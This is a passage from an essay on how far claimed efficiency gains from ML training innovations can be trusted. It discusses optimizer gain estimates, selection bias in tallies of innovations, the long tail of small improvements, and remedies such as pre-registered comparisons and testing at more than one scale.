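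Both results are plausible, because with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a gain of 1.1 and one of 1.4 produce losses that differ by only about 1.2 per cent. Other studies don't settle the matter. Qiu and colleagues cite one in which Muon kept a gain of 2 up to 1.5 billion parameters and another in which gains fell with size. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports gains in tokens of 1.4 to 1.7 for Muon and 1.3 to 1.7 for SOAP over most of the range it tested. But it varied the amount of text relative to model size, so a steady gain there doesn't show that the gain would hold in much larger models.

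For models of up to about a billion parameters, then, a claimed gain of 2 is more likely to be around 1.4. This is the same square-root correction as in the example of 100 ideas, although here the main cause is poor tuning rather than luck. A tally should also count only one of these optimizers, because they are alternatives to one another.

### What the tallies miss

Tallies also leave out real gains. Companies don't publish everything they discover, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their list omits innovations that are less widely known or underrepresented in the literature. They suggest that a long tail of such innovations could account for part of the unexplained factor of 6.5.

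About 38 innovations with a gain of 1.05 each would fill that gap, if their gains multiplied. At the noise level Zhao and colleagues found, a developer could not detect any one of them with a single run, but could still benefit from using them all together.

The example of 100 ideas also has a long tail of small gains. The 15 ideas ranked just below the five winners have true gains of only about 1.19x each, but these multiply to 13x, three times the winners' combined 4.4x. The total would be smaller if the gains overlap, as they often do for post-training techniques.

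Missing innovations also inflate the share of progress credited to the famous ones. On a log scale, the switch to Transformers and the better split between model size and data account for 88 per cent of the total that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, but only 72 per cent of the full 22,000-fold estimate. Overestimating a famous innovation's gain raises its share too, so the two errors compound in the shares, even if they partly cancel in the total.

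In his later essay, Gundlach says the sample partly reflects a selection effect, because he and his colleagues chose the improvements that had been most important historically. Those tend to be innovations whose gains hold steady or grow with scale. The sample left out tricks that work only at one size, such as a particular adjustment to the learning rate. For 2019 to 2023, he compares the gain of 2.85 predicted from the study's innovations with the 6.77 implied by the NanoGPT speedrun's rate of progress. He attributes some of the difference to speedrun tricks that wouldn't work on larger models, but thinks he and his colleagues probably missed some innovations as well.

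Small experiments can miss the most valuable ideas. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could reduce performance in small models but improve it in large ones. A laboratory that tests every idea on a small model first would discard that algorithm, so it would not appear in any later tally.

### Remedies

Researchers can avoid much of the hindsight problem by fixing the list of ideas before they see any results. They could test every new optimizer presented at one conference, for example, whether or not anyone still uses it. Davidson and colleagues recommend controlled experiments that compare enhanced and plain models from the same family on benchmarks specified in advance. Researchers should also commit to publishing the comparison with larger plain models however it turns out, so that cases where those models barely improve on smaller ones aren't more likely to be counted.

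The baseline needs as much tuning as the new method, but replicators disagree about how to ensure this. Narang and colleagues kept the settings fixed because they wanted to know whether a change helps without retuning. They made an exception for the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, and tried 25 configurations. According to Zhao and colleagues, 23 of them still did worse than the baseline. Wen and colleagues object that even similar optimizers can need very different settings. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW.

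If the settings stay fixed, a test measures what a developer would gain by adding the change to an existing recipe. Tuning the settings separately with and without the change measures what the change can achieve. With equal tuning effort, this second method better fits the definition of a compute-equivalent gain, which compares the best performance available for a given amount of compute.

The final test should use benchmarks that played no part in choosing the ideas, and it should measure more than loss. Zhao and colleagues found two changes to attention that raised loss by only 2.4 and 3.0 per cent but lowered average accuracy by 16 and 6 points. Offsetting even the 2.4 per cent increase in loss would take about 1.6 times as much compute, assuming a scaling exponent of 0.05.

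Testing at two or more scales can expose failures such as HybridNorm's, but detecting a gradual decline takes repeated runs. If benchmark scores are as noisy as those of Zhao and colleagues, and each model is trained only once, a fall in the gain from 1.4 to 1.1 is no larger than the typical error. Each of their smaller runs took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training all 20 models three times would take about 10²² FLOP, or one ten-thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP frontier run. A leading company could easily spare that much compute, though Zhao and colleagues lacked the resources for even eight more runs.

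Researchers should also report the gain per idea tried, using gains measured again after the winners were chosen:

gain per idea tried = (combined gain of the ideas kept)^(1 / number of ideas tried)

In the example, this is 4.4^(1/100), or about 1.015. At that rate, researchers would have to try about 47 ideas for each doubling of efficiency. If they judged only by the winners' reported gains, they would expect to need one or two ideas.
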